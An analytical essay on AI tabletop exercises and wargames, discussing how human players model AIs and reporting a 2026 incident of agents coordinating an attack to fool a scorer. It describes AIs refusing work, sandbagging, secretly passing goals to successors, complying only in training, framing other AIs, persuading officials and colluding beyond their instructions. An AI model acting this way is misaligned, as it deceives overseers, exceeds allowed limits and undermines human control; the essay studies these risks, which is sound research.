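Whether an AI can make sure of its successor's goals depends on what it learns first. Salib considers three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. They can arrive in six orders:

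| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
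| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third row is the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved before harder ones. An AI has to understand the danger before it can deliberately fix it, and humans already understand the danger without having a solution. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level AI, at least if the AIs get to decide.

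A commenter objected that this only works if alignment is close to impossible. If it is only slightly too hard for people, an AI slightly smarter than them might solve it and go on to build a successor. Someone replied that an AI that solved alignment when its company had told it to do capabilities research would have proved Manheim's point. That is true if the AI shares its solution with people who can use it. But a misaligned AI only needs to know how to pass on its own goals, and it could keep the method secret. The pause would then only delay a misaligned superintelligence.

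Another commenter suggested that an AI could use that time to get humans to solve parts of its alignment problem by presenting them as pure mathematics. It could also cause a small disaster, or frame another AI for one, to frighten governments into slowing research. An AI player could try either plan in a tabletop exercise, and the other players might mistake the result for good luck.

To refuse, the AI also has to believe that it hasn't solved alignment. One commenter pointed out that companies will favour AIs that get on with their research, and an AI that trusts current alignment methods will get more done. Training could therefore produce AIs that believe their successors are safe whether or not they are. Someone replied that AIs will see the danger more clearly as they become more capable. They may, but that doesn't help much if training keeps rewarding the wrong answer to this question.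 A person playing an AI in a game hasn't been through this training.

### When someone else may go ahead

An AI that refuses to build a successor can still lose to another AI that builds one. A commenter thought misaligned AIs would face the same pressure that keeps human developers racing, since each could expect another company's AI to go ahead anyway.

Some invented numbers show when refusing makes sense. Say the AI values the future at 0.5 if nobody builds a superintelligence. It has a 30% chance of building one that shares its goals, which is worth 1, and otherwise gets nothing. If it refuses, there is a probability c that a rival builds one instead, and the AI values that outcome at only 0.05. Then:

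Value of refusing = 0.5 × (1 − c) + 0.05 × c

Value of building = 0.3

The AI should refuse if c is below about 44%. If c is 80%, refusing is worth only 0.14, and the AI should build a successor that it expects to lose control of.

In the third game, the American AI could hold out partly because it was willing to hinder China. If sabotage cut the chance of a rival going ahead from 80% to 40%, refusing would be worth 0.32 and would narrowly be the better choice. Refusing to work while sabotaging a rival could therefore be a sensible strategy, even though the combination looked odd.

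Refusal gets harder to sustain as the number of AIs grows, because one mistaken AI is enough to break it. If five AIs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their successors are safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one builds them. Salib is more hopeful, because he reads research on algorithms and game theory as suggesting that AIs can cooperate more easily than people can. Manheim hopes this is true but isn't sure. In the game where all the AIs refused, cooperation would have been easy if one person was playing them all.

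The AI's own company can also go ahead without its consent. Manheim concedes that a company could punish refusals or keep trying until it gets an AI that agrees. Another commenter expected that an AI that understood this would avoid open refusal and might instead try to pass a secret goal from model to model until one was strong enough to stop AI research. One reply to the suggestion that companies could train refusals away was that an AI that can tell training from real work may learn to comply only in training. None of the three recollections mentions anyone retraining the AI. If the human players never thought of it, refusing was easier in those games than it would be for a real AI.

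### What happens in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AIs build successors first without knowing how to align them and later to serve themselves. Agent-3 helps build Agent-4 and tries to give it the goals in the spec. It fails for much the same reasons as the human staff. It can't tell success from failure well enough, and the people in charge are reluctant to give up performance for safety.

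Agent-3 doesn't refuse to continue. When staff ask it about the race, it mentions serious theoretical concerns and adds that current methods seem to be working well so far. It has learned to tell people what they want to hear, so this answer is close to the convenient beliefs the commenter feared. Agent-3 might privately believe something else, though.

Agent-4 is misaligned and knows it. In the race ending, it builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The misaligned AIs in the first game stopped because they thought they couldn't control what they built. Agent-4 may be better able to control its successor, because each copy is better at AI research than any human and 300,000 of them think at about 50 times human speed. Its goals may also be easier to pass on. It mainly wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid losing power, so a successor that shared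 only its love of research would give it part of what it wanted.

The difference matters for anyone using *AI 2027* as a guide to play. A facilitator who lets a misaligned AI build a loyal successor assumes that the AI can solve alignment for itself, while one who redraws the goals for each successor assumes the opposite.

### How the other players read a refusal

A refusal alone is weak evidence of whether an AI is aligned. The AIs in the first game refused because they were misaligned and feared creating something worse for themselves, while the other two AIs held back because they were aligned and worried about what people would do.

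The players who assumed that a sandbagging AI must be misaligned treated the sandbagging as much stronger evidence than it was. Suppose they initially thought the AI was 50% likely to be aligned. If misaligned AIs sandbag twice as often as aligned ones, seeing it sandbag should lower that estimate to 33%. The estimate should instead rise to 67% if aligned AIs sandbag twice as often. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for real systems.

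An explanation wouldn't have shown that the AI was aligned, because a misaligned AI could also claim to want a smooth transition. Companies may also be unwilling to listen. One commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* wondered what would happen if an AI doing alignment research told its company to slow down. The best arguments might be hard for people to follow, and executives would have strong reasons to carry on. They might press their researchers to train the AI to stop objecting. If the AI was aligned, they would be altering the one system that was trying to protect them.

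The demand in the third game is even harder to judge. An AI that won't work until its preferred people run the company is trying to choose who holds power over it. The participants could call it aligned because they knew its goals and its spec, but a president who had just taken over the company would see an AI resisting its lawful owners and attacking a foreign country on its own judgement. A power-seeking AI could make the same demand and name its own allies.

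The humans could learn more about a refusing AI by asking it to spend the pause on alignment research that outside experts can check, and to allow tests of the resulting methods on smaller systems. An aligned AI would have good reason to agree, and a misaligned AI might agree too, but the misaligned AI would then have to either give useful help or sandbag on work that people were checking.

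## Published exercises in which nobody plays the AI

In most of the better-documented exercises about advanced AI, nobody plays the AI. It appears as a technology that teams develop, an event in a briefing or a tool that criminals use, so no AI character can, for example, refuse to build its successor. The organisers of these exercises have published more about their methods and results than the AI Futures Project has, and their accounts give a fuller picture of how people behave when no AI character can respond.

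### AI as a technology to develop

Intelligence Rising grew out of a free-form role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. It usually has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Axios reported that the organisers can add another company if there are more players. Each turn covers about two years, and in it each team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its researchers among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries lead to which others. Teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power (influence).

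The top level of the tree offers two kinds of very powerful AI. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent with its own goals. The other is a collection of AI services that can do similar work without a single agent in charge. When a team deploys either kind, a die roll helps decide whether it is safe. Safety research from earlier turns seems to improve the odds that it is.

In Intelligence Rising, that roll comes at the end, after the developers have made their choices. Whether the AI is safe isn't settled until then, so it can't mislead them during the game. In the AI Futures exercise, the AI has goals from the first turn, and they can influence everything it does.

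The players of one online game published accounts of it. In the game, the United States and China had agreed to restrict research that would make AI more capable, but China was secretly building up its cyber power. The American team grew alarmed and told Alphabet it would ignore the company's work on cyber weapons. Alphabet's player pursued AGI instead, and did so publicly because he hadn't understood how secret moves worked. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China ended up ahead, spent years checking its own AI and deployed it safely after a roll of a ten-sided die.

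This game involved plenty of deception, all of it between people. In one case, a redrafted treaty left out China's promise not to hack anyone, and an American player signed it without noticing. He later said he'd had two minutes in which he could have sent the army to stop Alphabet, but didn't think of it in time. He came away with a new sense of how small a mistake might ruin everything.

### What 43 games suggested

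*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, with almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The three facilitators who ran the games each wrote answers to three questions about what they had learned from them, then worked together in a structured session to group their answers. Alexander Saeri, who hadn't facilitated any of the games, led this process. The preprint calls him an independent party, though he is one of its four authors. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 games, so for the rest they relied largely on memory, helped in some cases by a report to the client.

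Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that companies almost always raced when research was public. Companies also spent much time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves until the end. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

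In the online game, China spent years checking, which looks like an exception. That game may not have been one of the 43, or the facilitators may have counted only teams that held back a finished system. A published record of each game would show which explanation is right.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. In those that did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was cheating. Yet the games that went well often involved effective coordination between governments or a pause before anyone reached the most powerful AI. Players could apparently agree to stop before that point, but a team that was close to it wouldn't wait.

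Several teams often reached the top level together on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system meant a bad ending for everyone. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe falls to 64% with two teams and 51% with three. A tie may therefore reduce safety even if it helps the balance of power. In reality, the systems might succeed or fail together if their developers used the same safety methods, which would make a tie less dangerous than it is in the game.

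The design of the game explains some of these findings. The facilitators built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and deliberately made AI progress faster than they themselves expected. They could also introduce a breakthrough from outside, which would help several teams finish at once. The scoring probably encouraged racing as well. In the online game, a team could win by staying three points ahead of everyone else in one kind of power for a round. One player complained that the only possible outcomes were one team winning or everyone losing, and wished for a version in which all the teams could win together.

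The facilitators acknowledge other limitations. They designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they shared lessons with one another between games, so their impressions aren't independent. At least 39 of the games included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. Most players came from Europe and North America, and they tended to be young, well educated and affluent. One of the more surprising findings, that the people playing China were usually at least as careful about safety as those playing the United States, may therefore reflect how these players imagine the Chinese government more than what it would do. The facilitators note that a player can be confident in a role without being accurate.

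### AI as an event in a briefing

In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, the players face an AI that has already escaped. They act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of top officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page mentions hundreds of simulations of this general kind, but the Robot Insurgency report covers only four two-hour sessions, held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials.

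The session has two turns. In the first, the committee learns that a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the country and left 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, a briefing attributes the attack to AI agents that no one controls. They have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate with the committee. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so nothing the participants recommend in the first can change what the AI does in the second.

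Every participant's advice depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess would be damaging.

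A simple example illustrates how much good attribution would help the committee. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is, and that only the right response works. If it acts on its best guess, it succeeds 60% of the time. An investigation that is right 90% of the time would raise that to 90%. But if the investigation takes so long that even the right response works only half the time, the figure drops to 45%, and the committee should act on its guess instead. This may be why participants asked for attribution to be fast as well as reliable. They also looked for steps that would help in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

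All four groups wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but doubted the government could do it. They also wanted to set up a private channel with China to discuss rogue AI before any crisis. Once they knew what they were facing, they discussed counterattacks, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In the Washington game that Krueger described, a worldwide shutdown took months and a copy of the AI survived it. RAND's exercise ends before anyone finds out whether a shutdown works.

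Participants also wanted to know what a rogue AI might be after and how to talk to it. In a session like Adler's, the president could have asked the person playing the AI, who might have answered, lied or asked for something in return. RAND's groups could only add these questions to their list of things to study. That suits RAND's purpose of identifying what the government should prepare in advance, but it leaves out the conversation with the AI, which might be the most important one in such a crisis.

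Scripting the AI does have the advantage that all four groups faced nearly the same opponent, apart from small changes to the scenario between sessions. All four asked for a channel to China, which can't be because one AI player happened to be unusually frightening, though something in the shared script could have prompted it.

RAND's European branch used the same two-turn method with an AI that had no aims of its own. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer had the government's money and public support, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities but few safeguards.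 It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so the government could not control its use by pressuring one company.

The officials argued about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on a threshold beforehand. They had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to trust the developer's account of its risks. Moving against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. An AI player would have added little here, and someone playing the developer would have been more useful because the company knew things that the cabinet needed to find out.

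### Dropping the AI role, and keeping it

One adaptation of the AI 2027 exercise seems to have removed the AI role. Its published roles include governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, animal advocates, funders and the media, but no AI. An organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings ran the game in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played four rounds in three hours. The organisers had already run the original exercise once, unchanged, to learn how it worked, and had tried an earlier version of their own scenario.

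The scenario begins in January 2029, when China is introducing an AI-enabled system for raising caged chickens, both domestically and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. Everyone had to take the AGI into account from then on, but nobody played it.

In the Warsaw exercise, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike succeeded for a while, but once AGI existed, the company could replace them, and the US government ordered it to fire them. Because nobody played the AI, nobody had to decide whether the AGI would do the strikers' jobs. In the games described in the previous section, AIs refused work they objected to. An AI player in Warsaw might have joined the strike, or offered to break it in return for more freedom.

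The game was a useful warning for the advocates about their plans, because their usual campaigns had no time to work and worries about food supplies overrode concern for animals. Players also spent so much effort on the AI race that the organisers would force more of the action to be about animals if they ran the game again.

*The Endgame*, the 40-player game mentioned earlier, has an AI role and is included here only for contrast. It lasts three rounds, and besides the AI faction, groups of three play OpenAI, the US government, investors and the public. The organisers dropped the European Union from the game because its players had little to do. In the Berkeley playtest, the United States and China went to war early. The public mostly complained for two rounds, then tried to overthrow the US government, and the game ended without settling whether they had succeeded. With so much going on,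 the three AI players had to compete with everyone else for the game master's attention.

The essay *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* considers two ways to score a second version. In one, each faction has its own victory condition, and if the AI meets its condition, everyone else loses. This would give people a reason to cooperate against the AI while still trying to beat one another. They would also know from the start that the AI was an enemy, so they would never have to work out whether to trust it. The other option is to have no victory conditions and see what happens. That keeps the question of trust open, but the designer worries that it would be less satisfying to play.

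### What an AI player makes visible

The formats differ mainly in who decides what the AI does:

| Exercise | What the AI is | Who or what decides its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A technology that teams develop | A die roll at deployment and the facilitator's story |
| Robot Insurgency | An attacker in a briefing | The scenario's writers |
| RAND's European sessions | A tool that criminals misuse | The scenario's writers |
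| The animal-welfare game | A development announced halfway through | The organisers |
| *The Endgame* | A faction of three people | Its players, within the game master's rulings |
| AI Futures exercise | A character with its own goals | Its player, within the facilitator's rulings |

In all six exercises, an observer can watch people make decisions without enough information. Intelligence Rising is good at showing how players treat rivals, because the teams can spy, make treaties and break them. RAND's sessions show what officials ask for when they have two hours and incomplete intelligence. Neither needs an AI player for this, and leaving the role out removes one source of variation between groups.

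A group needs someone to play the AI if the exercise is to include bargaining, deception or refusal by the AI. That player can reject an offer and make another, choose what to tell the others about information they don't have, and refuse an order.

A script can include any of these moves, but it can't adapt them to the players' response. RAND could add a message in which the rogue AI offers to restore Los Angeles's water supply in exchange for a data centre. The committee's first reaction would be interesting, but if it then asked for proof or made a counteroffer, somebody would have to invent a reply and would therefore be playing the AI.

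### Why the endings can't be compared directly

No team in the Intelligence Rising study held back its most advanced AI, while some AI Futures games ended in a pause or had AIs that refused to go further. This difference is only weak evidence that people become more careful when the AI is a character they can talk to, because the two exercises differ in many other ways. Intelligence Rising covers years instead of months and rewards teams for winning, and the study left out games played with a set of policy options that the designers added in 2023.

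The animal-welfare game is a closer comparison because its organisers started from the AI 2027 exercise itself. Both of its versions ended with the United States and China heading towards war, whereas only a few AI Futures games have reached a world war. An AI player might help to keep the peace, by mediating or by taking control before a war can start, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the organisers also moved the starting date to 2029, changed most of the roles and recruited people from a different field. Their games stopped when a world war looked likely, so they might not count as wars by the AI Futures Project's standard.

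A fair test would use one scenario and randomly assign groups to either a scripted AI or an AI player with the same goals. It would also need several AI players, because the result might otherwise depend on one person's talent. If 20% of groups with a scripted AI and 50% of groups with an AI player chose a pause, organisers would need about 39 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That makes 78 games, compared with the 43 games over nearly four years that the Intelligence Rising study covers. In a two-hour format like RAND's, however, 78 games would take 156 hours, which is less time than the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have already spent.

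## How far a person can stand in for an advanced AI

When a person plays the AI in a tabletop exercise, the AI can bargain, deceive and refuse, but the player is still guessing at what a far more capable system would do. Some objections to this substitution have good replies, but whether others hold depends on information that nobody has published.

### Plans that no person could devise

Adler thought a real superintelligence would have made better plans than he did, and the same goes for anyone else who takes the role. One reply is that the share of games the AI wins is therefore a lower bound on how often a real one would win, since an AI with better plans should win at least as often from the same position.

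A human player's win rate is a lower bound on a real AI's only if the rest of the game is accurate. To win, the player has to think of a plan and the facilitator has to let it succeed. Suppose a real AI would find a promising plan for taking power 90% of the time, and a human player finds one 50% of the time. If such plans really work 20% of the time, the real AI would win 18% of the time. But if the facilitator gives them a 60% chance, the human player wins 30% of the games, so the game exaggerates the danger even though the human plans less well than the AI would. With these numbers, the lower bound holds only if the facilitator overstates a plan's chances by a factor of less than 1.8 (90 divided by 50).

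Designers of military games can base their odds on combat models, but facilitators of AGI exercises have no such model. In *Wargaming Approaches for Varied Warfighting Functions* (2026), a podcast from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, a designer explains how her team handles missile strikes. The team runs a combat model before the game, turns its output into a table of more and less likely results, and rolls dice during play to pick a result from the table.

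The argument is stronger when the AI gains power without a ruling from the facilitator. In Kulveit's game at The Curve, for instance, people decided for themselves to trust the AIs, so the facilitator didn't have to judge whether a brilliant manipulation would work. The result then depends on whether the people at the table behaved as real leaders would.

The people playing governments have limits too. A person playing the president has no intelligence service or staff, and may have half an hour to deal with several months of events. Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, can show how much this could matter. The Elo formula predicts a result only from the gap between two ratings. If a real AI and the governments opposing it were evenly matched, the AI would win 50% of the time. But if the person playing the AI were 400 points weaker than the real AI, and the people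 playing the governments were 600 points weaker than the real governments, the AI player would have a 200-point advantage and should win about 76% of the time.

In other ways, human players have it easier than real governments. They know they are in an exercise about dangerous AI, and the player acting as the American president can talk to China's leader across the table. A real president might get no such warning and might wait weeks for a meeting. It's hard to say which effect is larger, and therefore whether the bound holds.

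The purpose of an exercise can also affect the balance. A designer at IDA said that players shouldn't expect to win the kind of military game she makes, because they learn by failing. A facilitator who took the same view of an AGI exercise might make the humans' position harder than it would be in reality. That could help players learn, but it would make the number of human defeats less useful as evidence.

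Even if the bound holds for AI victories, it makes human victories less informative. In the Plan A game that Kwa played, a better planner might have found a way to prevent the pause, so someone who says the games understate the AI's chances can't treat the humans' victory as strong evidence that the policy works. The games may also understate how well things could go with an aligned AI, because a superintelligence that wanted to help might devise a treaty or a method of inspection that no player would think of.

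The lower bound also accounts only for ability. It assumes that a real AI would try to take power as often as the AI player does, but that depends on the real AI's goals.

*Two AI risk related game design ideas* describes an online strategy game that would at least make the gap in skill real. When a player builds a supercomputer, a new player from a higher skill level joins, starting with only that machine. An aligned newcomer wins if its creator wins, while an unaligned one wins only if everyone else loses. Alignment research centres lower the chance of getting an unaligned one. Software could settle most results, so the newcomer's success wouldn't depend on a facilitator's generosity. The organisers could also bring in newcomers of different strengths and see how much more often the strongest ones won. Skill at a strategy game is narrow, but this comparison would show whether better planning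 matters as much as the lower-bound argument assumes.

Another proposal is to let language models play the AIs. Language models already play AI companies in *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, and an AI agent played Beijing in an exercise described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

### When the goal draw decides the ending

A player who draws a misaligned goal is more likely to try to take over, so the mix of goals in the draw affects how often takeovers happen. Suppose AIs take over in 80% of games with a misaligned AI and in 10% of the rest. If m is the share of draws that are misaligned, then:

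Overall takeover rate = 0.8 × m + 0.1 × (1 − m)

| Share of draws that are misaligned | Overall takeover rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 31% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 73% |

The players behave the same way in every row. The designers can move the result from 31% to 52% by changing only the roll table, so the overall rate partly reflects their assumptions about alignment.

An exercise still has to assume something. CSIS describes a worse approach that is common in military gaming. If a crisis game begins with China's leaders committed to war, its forces fully mobilised and the American military out of position, China always wins. CSIS recommends writing a series of scenarios with different starting conditions. The goal draw already varies one important condition.

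The two separate rates, 80% and 10%, would be much more useful than the overall rate of 52%. Readers who think misalignment is very likely or very unlikely could combine them with their own value for m. They can't work out the separate rates from the overall rate, because different pairs can produce the same result. With 60% of draws misaligned, takeovers in 67% of misaligned games and 30% of the others would also give about 52%.

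Thirty games might be enough to show a large difference. If AIs took over in 14 of 18 games with a misaligned AI and in 1 of 12 with an aligned one, the standard 95% ranges for the takeover rates would be about 55–91% and 1–35%. The ranges should be wider because games with the same designers and facilitators aren't independent, but a gap that large would still be worth knowing about.

The organisers would also have to decide which goals count as misaligned. The AI in Optimal China sought power but kept within ethical limits, so it could go in either group. If the AIs in the four misaligned games without a takeover all had mixed goals like that, counting them as aligned would raise the takeover rate for misaligned AIs from 78% to 100% and lower the rate for aligned ones from 8% to 6%. The organisers should therefore classify each goal before play begins, when nobody knows how the game will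 end.

### Abilities that the game assumes

A facilitator has to make assumptions about what the AI can do and when. One of the most important is how persuasive it is. Kwa thought persuasion could give AIs effective control early in a game, though he doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive.

There is now some good evidence on whether people can match AI at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

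The debaters moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. The AIs moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, or roughly one and a half times as far. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

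These results bear on an argument Mowshowitz heard from some people at The Curve, that the best human persuaders were already close to the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each human persuader was in their first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for the AIs. At least in short written conversations, it was possible to be much more persuasive than the best people they tested.

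The AIs seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

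A president might be partly protected from such an adviser. If aides cut the AI's advice to one page, they remove much of the material that made it persuasive in the experiments. The AI's advantage was also smaller, though still clear, among people who already knew more about the issue. But an AI that could write separately to the president and every aide would bypass the one-page summary.

The experiments don't cover much of what happens in the games:

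- The persuaders and the people they talked to were strangers, whereas an AI adviser might have worked with an official for months.
- Everyone communicated by text. Speech and face-to-face meetings could help either side.
- The people being persuaded had signed up for paid online studies. None of them had a cabinet, a legal department or a rival adviser in the conversation.
- Agreeing with a policy or giving away part of £1 is very different from putting an AI in charge of an army.

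Most of the effect also faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI adviser in a game could keep renewing its influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain these effects or add to them.

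This is a reason for a facilitator to give an AI better odds than a skilled human adviser who makes the same case in writing. It gives much less support for letting the AI win over a whole government in one turn. Suppose an official's willingness to give an AI more control is 30 out of 100. A 13-point shift would raise it to 43, a large change for one conversation, but the official would still be against the idea. The experiments also tested models available in late 2025 and early 2026, while the AI in the game may be far more capable.

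### Who plays, and which games people hear about

The project's players came largely by word of mouth and are an unusual group, and those who write about the games are also close to the organisers. Two of the fullest accounts of play come from Adler and Mowshowitz, whom AI Futures Project names among the hundreds of reviewers it thanks for commenting on *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the games. This doesn't mean they agree with the scenario, since the list also includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is close.

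Confidentiality makes the accounts harder to check. Readers can't compare Kwa's version with the AI player's, for example, and they may not be able to tell whether two anonymous stories describe the same session. Confidentiality is useful because a serving official may speak more freely if nobody can quote them, but the organisers could publish each game's starting goals and ending without naming any players.

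People are also more likely to write about a game in which something strange happened. The person who passed on the story of the sandbagging AI had asked whether anyone collected such stories, because the few they'd heard were interesting and very funny. People probably wouldn't pass on a story about a dull game in which everyone ran out of time.

Selective reporting can badly distort how common striking games seem. Suppose 10 out of 30 games have a striking ending, and each of those has a 50% chance of being written up, compared with 5% for an ordinary game. On average, readers would see five accounts of striking games and one of an ordinary game. They'd conclude that about 83% of games were striking, when the true figure was 33%. The three stories of AIs that refused to build successors may have been selected in a similar way, so they show that players sometimes chose to refuse but not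 how often.

The organisers' summary is less affected by this filter because it covers all their games, though it gives frequencies only in words like "sometimes". Even a complete list would need careful reading. The designers at IDA reject the idea that running a wargame once shows how real events will go. One of them said games are better at creating questions than answers, and described them as one stage in a cycle of research that also includes modelling and other analysis. Repetition helps, but as the calculation for 30 games showed, outcomes that never came up can still be a real possibility.

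Selection is less of a problem if an exercise is meant to produce ideas. A single game can reveal a possibility nobody had considered, such as an aligned AI that everyone mistakes for a misaligned one. Someone then has to use other methods to investigate how likely it is.

### Coordination between AIs in July 2026

When one person plays every copy of an AI, the copies cooperate perfectly. Until recently, there was little to compare this with. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) examined how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety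 organisation.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and most or all of the others were copies of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, so they shared an interest in fooling the automated scorer. The attack was part of that effort, since they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. They joined in because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

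This resembles the games in that separate copies cooperated on a large scale, against the wishes of the people running them and without being told to form a group. A facilitator who assumed that AIs in separate tests could never find each other would have been wrong.

But the agents had to discover each other, ask for help and divide up the work, which copies played by one person don't have to do. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and complained about duplicated effort. The group developed rules for sharing equipment, including ways to put work on hold or veto it, but coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. A facilitator could reflect this by making the AI player spend time on coordination, or by giving some of the copies to a second player. The agents' reliance on written messages also gives some support to Adler's advice to monitor them.

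The incident complicates one player's view that myopic reward hacking was an optimistic goal to draw. The agents in July mostly seem to have been after a passing score, but they still spent days attacking another company. Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others, which a purely myopic reward hacker wouldn't do. To get a draw that resembles this behaviour, designers may need to add a goal such as "help other copies succeed".

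None of this validates the games, because an exercise that portrays many kinds of AI behaviour will probably get something right by luck. If players act out ten behaviours, and each has an independent 20% chance of resembling some real event within a year, the chance of at least one match is 89%. Organisers could test the games more fairly by writing down beforehand which behaviours they expect and under what conditions, then counting the misses as well as the matches.

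Cheating on a test is also very different from taking over a country. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how training had led to it. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's requests. Players in the games usually assume that the AIs cooperate because they share long-term goals, but an AI that cooperates out of habit might stop when the task ends.

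The evidence about the incident has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the agents under investigation were copies of that model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Cotra and Greenblatt are also listed as reviewers of *AI 2027*. Even so, the investigators could examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, far more than anyone has published about a tabletop exercise.

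### Better records

The easiest improvement would be for the organisers to publish their rules, including the table of goals and the odds of drawing each one. They would also need to publish notes on each session, because facilitators improvise. One of the designers at IDA said that she had never run a game exactly by the rulebook, and another had done so once.

The notes for one game could fit on a page listing the starting date, the goal drawn, any later change to that goal, the odds and result of each important roll, and the ending. The organisers should publish a page for every game, including uneventful ones. If they announced each session in advance, outsiders could see when a record was missing. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they registered their experiments and analysis plans before collecting data.

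CSIS finds much the same problem in military games. Reports usually include the scenario and a turn-by-turn story but little about methods, which makes even basic findings difficult to replicate. CSIS wants reports to explain how and why players reached their decisions. It also mentions researcher Jacquelyn Schneider's effort to create a repository of games, which could be a useful model for AGI exercises.

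If the organisers repeat games with one change at a time, they could begin with the facilitator, and they wouldn't need a full session to do it. They could give five facilitators the same written account of an AI's move and the humans' precautions, and ask each for the odds of success without letting them confer. If the answers ranged from 10% to 60%, an AI that had to succeed at three such moves to take over would have a 0.1% chance with the strictest facilitator and about a 22% chance with the most generous one. The ending would then depend heavily on who runs the game. If the answers were close together, the choice of facilitator would matter less, though the odds could still be wrong.

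The organisers could also save the position halfway through a game and have several groups continue from it, each with a different AI player but the same goal. If one AI player takes over and another chooses to wait, the difference must come from the people or the dice.

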